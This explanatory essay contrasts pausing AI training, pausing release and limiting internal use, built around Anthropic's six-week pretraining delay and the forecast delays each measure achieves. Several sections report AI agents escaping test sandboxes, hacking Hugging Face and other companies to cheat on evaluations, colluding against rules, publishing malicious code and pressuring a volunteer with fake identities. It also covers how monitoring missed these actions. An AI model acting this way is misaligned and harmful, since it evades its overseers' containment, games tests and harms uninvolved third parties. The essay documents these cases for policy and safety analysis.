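# Pausing AI Training and Pausing AI Release: What Each Reduces and How Labs Carry Them Out

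## The stages at which an AI model can be paused

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. According to the passage quoted the same day in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Alignment is how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend.

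Several news outlets reported instead that Anthropic had paused the release of a model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was "pausing the release of its latest AI model" and that its researchers would have six more weeks to build protections for it. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) makes the same claim in its title. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a paused release in one sentence and postponed training in the next, as if they were the same event. The model does not exist yet, and Anthropic will start making it in January at the earliest, but a reader of these stories would picture a finished model that customers could use in January.

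The reporters' confusion is partly understandable, because Amodei disclosed two further measures elsewhere in the essay, in sentences that Johnson quotes. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far) because its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses, were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own use of a frontier model while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the release pause, but that was a separate decision, and the six weeks did not apply to it. *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) is one of the few short reports that distinguished the postponed training from the postponed launches.

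A company that pauses a release already has the more capable model that pausing training would have prevented. It can use the model internally, the model can misbehave, and someone can steal it. Which of these dangers are present depends on the model's stage of development.

### One model, from plan to open weights

In the planning stage, a company building a new frontier model chooses the data, the size of the model and the amount of computing power to use. The model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can use it or be harmed by it. The company can still change its mind and lose only some preparation work. Anthropic's delay falls in this stage, just before pretraining.

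Once pretraining begins, the model has weights that grow more valuable as training continues. Only the company's technical staff can run them. The main danger to outsiders is theft, because a thief can run the model without the safeguards the company would have put around it. The company can undo pretraining by deleting its own copy of the weights, but it cannot delete a stolen copy. The weights need protection as soon as they are worth stealing, which is probably why Amodei tied better security to the start of pretraining rather than to the launch.

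The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, and receives rewards for good results. Only the company has access to the model at this point, but the model now runs commands and uses tools, normally inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside it. If the sandbox fails, the model can harm people who have never heard of it. The company can discard a badly trained version and return to an earlier one, but it can't undo anything the model did outside the sandbox.

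The same holds for testing, when staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do and how it behaves. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. A release pause would not have protected any of the victims, because the harm came from work inside the companies.

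In internal use, access to the model expands from the people who build and test it to the company's other employees and the automated agents working for them. They use it to write code, run experiments and design later models. Axios reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Errors or sabotage by the model would hurt the company first, but outsiders are exposed as well, and a hidden flaw could pass into the next model. The company can cut off access in minutes, but this doesn't fully undo the step, because the code and research results the model has produced stay in use and the next model may be built using them.

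A model at this stage can already have major effects outside the lab. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure alone pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

The next stage is a limited release, in which the company gives access to a chosen group of customers, such as a few firms or a government agency. The company knows who they are and can monitor what they do. Harm can reach those customers and the people they deal with, and a stolen login could give access to someone more dangerous. The company can end the limited release by closing the accounts.

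General release opens the model to any customer, in an app or through a programming interface. Anyone can then try to misuse it, so anyone can become a target. But the model still runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can add a filter, slow down a suspicious user or withdraw the model. It cannot recall what people have already made with the model's help, such as a working program for breaking into a bank.

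The last step, which many companies never take, is publishing the model's weights. Anyone can then download them, run them privately and train away the safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw the model because it cannot recall the copies. Axios mentions this as one of the fears about Chinese open-weight models, which spread advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government.

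In practice, the stages overlap and repeat. Companies test models during training, return to RL after a bad test result, and often let staff use a model before its final version is ready. To understand what a company means by "paused," readers therefore need to know which activity has stopped and for which model.

### Three things a company can stop

A **training pause** stops or delays the start of some or all training of more capable models. A **release pause** delays giving a trained model to customers, while the company keeps it. **Internal use**, which many sources call "internal deployment", is a company's use of its own model for its own work, before or without release. A company can limit internal use too. Each of these three measures is possible without the other two.

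Anthropic's training pause, for instance, does not change the availability of its current models, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Nor does it stop all training, since Anthropic postponed pretraining and can continue RL on models it has already pretrained. A commenter called Archimedes suggested under StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages anyway. That is speculation, but it is consistent with a delay to pretraining. Research also continues, as Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* when comparing the delay with other measures.

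A company can pause releases without slowing its research. It can withhold a finished model from customers, use that model to help develop the next one, and start training the next one on schedule. This looks like restraint from outside because no new product appears, but the gap between the models the company has and those the public has seen grows.

A lab can also limit only its internal use of a model. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wording, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), does not cover sales or training, so Anthropic could sell the model and start pretraining another during the 14 days without breaking the promise.

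In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The case connects two of the stages, because the company delayed training future models in response to a problem with one it already had. That may well be sensible, since a company that cannot contain one model has reason not to make a stronger one. But the delay does not contain the existing model. To do that, the company needs better sandboxes or tighter limits on use.

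### "Pause", "delay", "hold" and "pacing"

The terms used for pausing can leave unclear which stage is meant. StanislavKrym wrote in a title that pretraining was "paused", while Amodei, in the passage below it, wrote "delayed", which is more exact because no training run stopped midway. Gangwar's "delayed its next Claude model" could refer to training or to launch. Amodei also writes that much depends on whether developers are willing "to hold it back when something looks wrong", but a company might hold a model back from customers, from its own staff or from further training, and these are different precautions.

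"Deployment" is just as ambiguous. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds". Another passage that Lifland quotes makes clear that Amodei wants governments to be able to block internal deployments as well as commercial releases, though a casual reader will take "deployment" to mean only release.

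In its broadest sense, a pause means stopping AI development as a whole. Amodei rejects this. "Stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", he writes, although the press summarized his essay as a call for a pause. He asks instead for pacing, which he had described two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his account, pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. So a company can, without contradiction, pause one training run for the sake of pacing and oppose a general pause.

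AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as regulating when developers in a particular jurisdiction build AIs above a chosen level of capability. Under this definition, a release pause does not count as pacing, because the company has already built the model it is withholding.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 letter

The best-known request for a pause concerned training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that they wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They did not ask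 companies to withdraw existing products, including GPT-4, or to stop training weaker systems. Akhil's *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (2023) described the request as a pause on training large models.

No such pause followed. Governments paid more attention to AI, but the companies sped up and invested heavily in infrastructure, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In 2025 the institute demanded more, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) put the number of signatories at over 50,000. This demand also applied to development, and it had no end date.

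In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The count had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when Gottheimer, a US congressman, backed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted these tools to build on existing work to monitor model releases and also cover the earlier stages, when companies develop the models.

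The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator thezvi thinks so many could sign because the letter separates preparing for an intervention from carrying one out, and "pacing" from older words such as pause and shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but the signatories differed on whether a slowdown is needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he believes that everyone must coordinate to slow the race, while his colleague Dean Ball signed saying he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed, according to a count that thezvi reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants far stronger measures, called the letter soft-pedalling.

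Amodei supports slowing down now, though he did not in 2023. In September 2026 he wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or cheating, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

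This is a reasonable answer for alignment research, which needs capable models to study. It is a weaker answer to the 2023 letter's other concerns, which included propaganda and the automation of jobs. Legislators could have started work on those without waiting for a more deceptive model. Amodei partly concedes this when he lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing today.

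## Which risks each kind of pause reduces

A pause prevents harm only if it stops the activity that causes the harm. Amodei's case for pacing is mainly about models that misbehave, but others want to slow AI down because they worry about hackers, spies, unemployment or companies with too much power. These dangers arise at different stages of a model's development, so a pause that reduces one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

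### Six risks and where they arise

Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so a release pause prevents that misuse until the pause ends. A training pause prevents only the misuse of models that would have come later. Limiting internal use has little effect on misuse, except by the rare employee who would misuse the model.

It isn't always clear whether customers have access to a model, because a developer can sell the same model in more than one form. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's system card, which describes the models and their tests. Fable 5 is on general release, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, the more dangerous form, goes only to vetted partners who defend important software.

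Thieves can steal a model's weights from pretraining onward. A release pause hardly reduces this risk, because customers who use a model through an app never receive the weights, and the company has to store them either way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by early April 2026, when the public had no access to any Mythos model, the company's security team had already concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A training pause keeps a company from having to protect even more valuable weights, but it still has to protect the ones it has. Limiting internal use helps somewhat if it reduces the number of people and automated agents that can reach the systems holding the weights.

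A model can do harm on its own as soon as it can use tools, which usually means from RL onward. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that more capable models are riskier to build and test in-house. A training pause can reduce these risks and a release pause cannot, but it matters which training stops. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 RL tasks on which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this extra training did not misbehave to the same degree. Models therefore seem to learn some of this behaviour in RL, though Anthropic does not think that cheating in training is the only cause. A company that delays pretraining but continues RL may be stopping the wrong activity.

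AI speeds up AI research mainly through internal use, so a company benefits whether or not customers have the model. A training pause stops the company from turning the results into a new frontier model, but the research can continue. A release pause only keeps the model from researchers elsewhere. That has some value, and Anthropic evidently thought so, because it released Fable 5 with limits on the model's help with building highly capable AI. At first it didn't tell users about the limits. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, researchers protested, and Anthropic changed the limits so that users would know when they applied.

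A model disrupts jobs and institutions only when many people and firms use it, so most of the disruption comes after general release. A release pause delays it, but if the company keeps improving its models in the meantime, the public later has to adapt to a bigger change at once. A training pause limits how far the disruption can go, though employers may need years to make full use of the models they can already buy.

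The last risk is the power a company gains when it alone has the best models, even if it has no customers for them. It could outdo its competitors, find security flaws in everyone else's software or try to shape public opinion. A release pause makes this risk worse, since it keeps everyone else from having the model. A limit on internal use reduces it, because the company gains little power from a model it doesn't use.

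| Risk | Where it arises | Training pause | Release pause | Limit on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Limited release onward | Prevents misuse of later models only | Prevents misuse of the withheld model while the pause lasts | Little effect |
| Theft of model weights | Pretraining onward | Avoids a more valuable target; existing weights stay at risk | Little effect | Helps somewhat, if fewer people and agents have access |
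| Harmful action by a model during training or testing | RL and testing | Prevents it in models that the company has not yet trained | No effect | Helps only if the limit covers tests |
| AI speeding up AI research | Internal use | Slows it; research with existing models continues | Affects only researchers outside the company | Reduces it directly |
| Disruption of jobs and institutions | General release onward | Limits later disruption | Delays it, but can make it more sudden | Little effect |
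| Power held by those who alone have the best models | As soon as one group can use a model that others lack | Stops the company from extending its lead | Makes it worse | Reduces it |

The entries are about the company that pauses. A rival that carries on can still cause any of these harms.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, is a good test of the third row. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its cybersecurity evaluation to find out the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation.

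According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a Modal customer's application, though Modal says the attack did not compromise its own platform. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated with one another and 700 that joined the attack. The three work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

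The agents ran on two models, and an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI wrote in its August report that it had never intended to release this model and that only a small number of its staff had used it. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), published two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, described the model as "not yet released to the public", which sounds as if a release was planned.

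The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June for a small group that the US government had vetted. It released Sol generally on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). The tests began on 8 July and the break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, so customers could already use Sol when its agents joined the attack. But those agents ran on a test version without the filters against hacking that customers' versions have.

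A release pause would almost certainly not have prevented the break-in. It could not have affected a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI would still have had good reason to test Sol during a pause, because it runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Sol was still in limited preview when the tests began, and that restriction did not prevent the break-in.

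A training pause could have prevented much of the harm, but only if it had started early enough. In May and June, OpenAI began the RL runs that led to the research model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that forbidden communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of these runs. An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May. If OpenAI had stopped RL then, the research model might never have become what it was in July. Pausing on 1 July would have been too late, and delaying the next model's pretraining would have changed nothing.

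A limit on internal use would have helped only if it had covered testing, because few employees had access to the research model. Better supervision of the tests would have been more useful. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company also missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when an alert led staff to a test in which agents were already communicating and probing the network. OpenAI reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test.

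On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. One of the models involved belonged to the same family as Astra, then the company's next model, but OpenAI did not intend to release this version either. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which is about the strictest possible limit on internal use. In August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a two-week training pause, which applied to other models.

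### The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had told a Claude model to break into a fictional target as an exercise, and had told it that it had no internet access. The models did have access, because an outside testing partner's environment was misconfigured, and they attacked real organisations.

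In the incident that Anthropic at first considered the most harmful, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and access to a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package mentioned earlier, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's systems and stopped once it recognised that the company was real. However, when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the attempts. The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

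Two of these four models were certainly not on sale. The early version of Opus 4.6 was a snapshot of a model still in development, and the research model was "not intended for general release", according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic did release Opus 4.7 to customers and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, but in its July account it dated only the earliest incidents, to April, so either model may or may not have been released by the time it was tested.

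This uncertainty matters little for judging a release pause, because all the incidents took place in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Anthropic ran the models in those tests without the safeguards against hacking that it adds for the public. Withholding the models from customers would not have stopped the tests. A training pause would have helped only if it had begun before Anthropic trained these models. To prevent the incidents, a limit on internal use would have had to cover tests on a partner's systems as well as Anthropic's own.

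The safeguards that come with a release would have been more effective. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that running its hacking test with the software and instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise its infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. These are the companies' own estimates, but they suggest that for this kind of harm, a model can be more dangerous in its developer's tests than on general release.

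Another incident occurred in late July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of these runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

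Both models were available to at least some customers by then, but not in the versions that AISI tested. So a release pause would probably not have helped unless it had also kept the models from government testers. An ordinary limit on internal use would not have helped either, because the tests took place outside the companies. AISI warns of harm from agents in an "internal research or privileged-access setting", and none of the three measures covers privileged access unless the company explicitly includes outside testers.

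### What a training pause leaves untouched

People can still misuse released models during a training pause. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group of hackers who the company believes worked for the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. If Anthropic had stopped all training the day before the attacks began, it would not have hindered the hackers, because they were using a model that was already available.

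Existing models can also become more useful without further training when people give them better tools, more time to reason or more copies of themselves to work with. The Hugging Face incident is a disturbing example. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. They did this by sharing discoveries and dividing the work. Training contributed, because OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and cooperate, but the agents organised themselves afterwards, within a few days. The amount of reasoning also mattered, as OpenAI says the main drivers of the attack were agents that reasoned at great length.

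A training pause therefore doesn't freeze what AI can do. The same weights may be considerably more capable in the sixth month of a pause than in the first. The software around a model can also make it safer, as OpenAI's experiment with the ChatGPT setup shows. A company can use a training pause to improve those protections and has little reason not to.

A more awkward problem is that the newest models are sometimes the best behaved. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package, this time as a real simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks more alignment training during RL may explain part of the improvement.

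If the company had stopped all training after Mythos 5, its customers and staff would have had to keep using the worse-behaved model. I would not read too much into this, since 30% is still alarming and a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But it is a good reason for a pause to allow training that makes existing models safer.

### What a release pause can make worse

A release pause can open a large gap between private and public models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reports a "striking leap" in test scores. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public did not get a model of this class until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. For those two months, only Anthropic and its chosen partners had access to these abilities.

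People could at least read about those models. OpenAI describes its internal research model behind the July incidents as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic considers its own roughly equal to Mythos 5, yet the public knew much less about these two. Companies usually publish tests and safety information when they launch a model. If they never launch it, outsiders may first hear of it when something goes wrong.

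Restricting access to AI can also hurt people who defend computer systems. When Hugging Face was trying to repel OpenAI's agents, its staff first turned to a model from a leading US lab, but the model's safeguards against hacking got in the way. They then used an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face did have access to the US model, so this is an argument against clumsy safeguards rather than against a release pause, but a release pause would have left the defenders with even less to work with. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

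OpenAI takes a similar view. "We believe in broad access," the company wrote when it announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which it planned to make generally available within weeks. It said it had spent several weeks "finding weaknesses, pressure-testing our system, and hardening it against real-world attacks". Axios reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. In its August account, OpenAI also wrote that it expects "many external models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities". If that is right, withholding a model gives defenders only a little more time to prepare, and they have to do so without a model they will need.

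Gradual release also lets a company learn from mistakes that its tests missed. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5, and says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably represent a model's behaviour in real use. OpenAI likewise warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Ordinary customers try things that testers never thought of. Anthropic learned how the hackers of 2025 worked by observing them as they used its product. During a release pause, a company gets much less of this information and must rely more on tests it knows are incomplete.

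The objection to learning from release is that some harms cannot be undone. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company can correct the fault and the customer can usually correct the tax return. If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, the company may learn from it too late to protect many people. Hacking is somewhere in between, because a company can repair its systems but cannot make stolen data secret again. Anthropic at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release, and when it released Fable 5, it added safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

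The case for gradual release seems strong to me when people can recover from the harms, provided the company watches what happens and reacts quickly. It is much weaker when a single misuse could kill thousands. A company that expects such harm has good reason to wait, even though it learns less and gains more power by waiting.

### A separate lever for each risk

Since the risks arise in different places, a government could use a different instrument for each, as a June 2026 proposal does. The proposal expresses uncertainty about whether slowing AI down is desirable at all, but argues that if governments ever have to do it, a six-month halt to training runs would be too blunt by itself.

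To reduce the risk of losing control over AI, the proposal would limit the computing power that companies use for research and development. It would set a hard cap on the total and tax use below that cap at a rate that rises with the amount. A separate cap on the size of any single training run would make evasion harder. The hard caps are for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes control or enables catastrophic misuse. The tax is for broader social harms that grow more smoothly with capability and that society needs time to adapt to.

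To address mass unemployment, the proposal would tax the deployment of AI above a certain capability level. The reasoning is that job losses depend on how intensively employers use powerful AI, so a government could influence how quickly jobs are lost by making that use more expensive. It could adjust the tax rate as evidence comes in, whereas a release pause can only allow or block access.

Matching each measure to a particular risk is sensible. During a training pause, a company can move its computers from training to experiments and have its existing models run those experiments. A cap on all research computing would limit this. But the cap would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI calls the test that led to it routine, and a routine test is unlikely to use a large share of a big lab's computing power. Secure sandboxes and close monitoring matter more for that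 kind of accident than the amount of computing.

The tax on deployment would also make powerful models more expensive for the defenders whom Delangue wants to help, unless the government exempted them. And if the tax applied only to sales, a company would have a reason to keep its best models for itself and sell what they produce, such as software or new drugs. Jobs could then disappear anyway, while the company gained more power. To prevent this, the government would also have to tax a company's own use of its models.

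## How much each pause slows capability research and helps safety research

A tax or a cap on computing slows AI development by making it harder for researchers to get something they need. A pause can gain time only if it does the same.

Capability research, which aims to make models more capable, has four main inputs: computing power for experiments, computing power for the final training run, human researchers, and AI researchers, which are agents that write code and run experiments. The experiments test new algorithms and training data, usually on small models, and the final training run uses the best ideas to produce a finished model. AI researchers also run on chips, so a company that is short of computing power is short of them too.

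Any measure that really slows development must reduce one of these inputs or make the company use them less efficiently, as Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out. Losing part of one input slows research without stopping it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

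labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45,

where labour includes AI agents. If a company halves its research computing and keeps its labour constant, progress continues at 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former pace.

The table compares four measures. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a model to build more capable ones. A cap limits the share of a company's computing power that it may use for capability research.

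| Input | Pretraining pause | Release pause | Waiting period | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | Stays, and may grow | Stays, and may grow | Stays | Shrinks |
| Computing for final training runs | Pretraining stops; RL can continue | Stays, and may grow | Stays | Shrinks |
| Human researchers | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay, but can run fewer experiments |
| AI researchers | Existing models stay; the next one comes late | Stay, including the withheld model | The newest model is unavailable for a while | Fewer copies can run |

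Some entries are marked "may grow" because companies can move chips from one use to another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool." A company that moves its pretraining chips to experiments discovers more during the pause than it would have otherwise.

None of the four measures takes human researchers off capability work, so a company has to reassign them itself. Anthropic is apparently also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, according to RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post. That could easily matter more than the delay that made the headlines, depending on how many people move and for how long.

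### The estimated delays on one scale

Most available estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its computer model simulates how computing and labour produce progress, with AI doing more of the research as it improves. Many quantities in the model are uncertain, so the forecasters run it with many values and report the median result.

Delay is measured against two milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when AI fully automates AI research. A company at this point would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best humans in the world. The later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. "Takeoff" is the period of fast progress in which AI takes over AI research and then goes beyond it.

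The estimates for the pretraining delay and the waiting periods come from Lifland, and the one for the cap from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Assumed use | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Once, while research continues | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | Same estimate |
| 14-day waiting period | Throughout takeoff | About 14 days | About 28 days |
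| 60- to 90-day waiting period | From January 2027, for every improved model | About 60 days | About 105–150 days |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | From January 2027 | About 365 days, for the "intelligence explosion" as a whole | Same estimate |

The table somewhat favors the other three over the pretraining delay, because they are standing rules and the delay happens only once. Even so, the delay looks weak for its length. It holds up a training run for 42 days and sets dangerous capabilities back by about 2.5 days, or 6% of that time.

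A waiting period does better because it applies again to each new model. While the newest model is held back, researchers have to use an older one. This slows their work, so the next model arrives later and is then held back too. The effect grows during takeoff, because using a model that is two weeks old is a bigger handicap when models are improving fast. This is probably why the delay to the later milestone is about twice as long.

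If Anthropic drops its 14-day experiment before takeoff is well under way, it will get much less than the two and four weeks in the table. Lifland also calls the assumption behind the 60- to 90-day estimate generous, because a real rule might not cover every small improvement.

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei, by contrast, calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because six weeks is a lot for one company to give up in a close race but can still have almost no effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

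### How far to trust the estimates

By November, AI had sped up Anthropic's progress more than the model behind most of these numbers had predicted. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this by November.

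They responded by moving their forecasts earlier. All of them now expect automated AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of automated white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. When they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date for automated AI research is February 2027. If that date were right, a rule that began in January would have hardly any time to work before the first milestone.

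The forecasts also depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that separates two kinds of research judgment, knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale and knowing whether a good test score means that a model is useful. When both improve quickly, the variant predicts automated white-collar work in June 2027. When the second kind improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves back 20 months to February 2029, a longer delay than any measure in the table is supposed to achieve.

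So the exact figures deserve little weight. The order of the measures is more believable, because it follows from what each one takes away from researchers, and the gaps between days, weeks, months and a year are large. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

### Why a six-week delay costs only days

While Anthropic postpones pretraining, its researchers keep looking for better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a company gets out of a given amount of computation. Suppose it grows sixfold a year. In six weeks it then grows by a factor of

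6^(6/52) ≈ 1.23.

A run that starts six weeks late, on the same chips and for the same number of days, therefore gets about 1.23 times the effective compute (raw computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The model arrives late, but it is better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, which would make the factor 1.16.

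Anthropic loses the new model's help with its own research for those six weeks. It may also get less than the full factor of 1.23, because engineers settle much of a large run's design in advance, and some new ideas will come too late or will not work at that scale.

This catching up is an example of overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. An overhang cancels a delay only if progress can return roughly to where it would have been, and either the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it. If a government lifts a restriction slowly, or if catching up takes years, much of the delay remains.

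Anthropic's delay meets both conditions fairly well. Pretraining can start at full scale in January, and the improved algorithms will be ready. A pause that also stopped experiments would leave the company with fewer new ideas to use when it ended.

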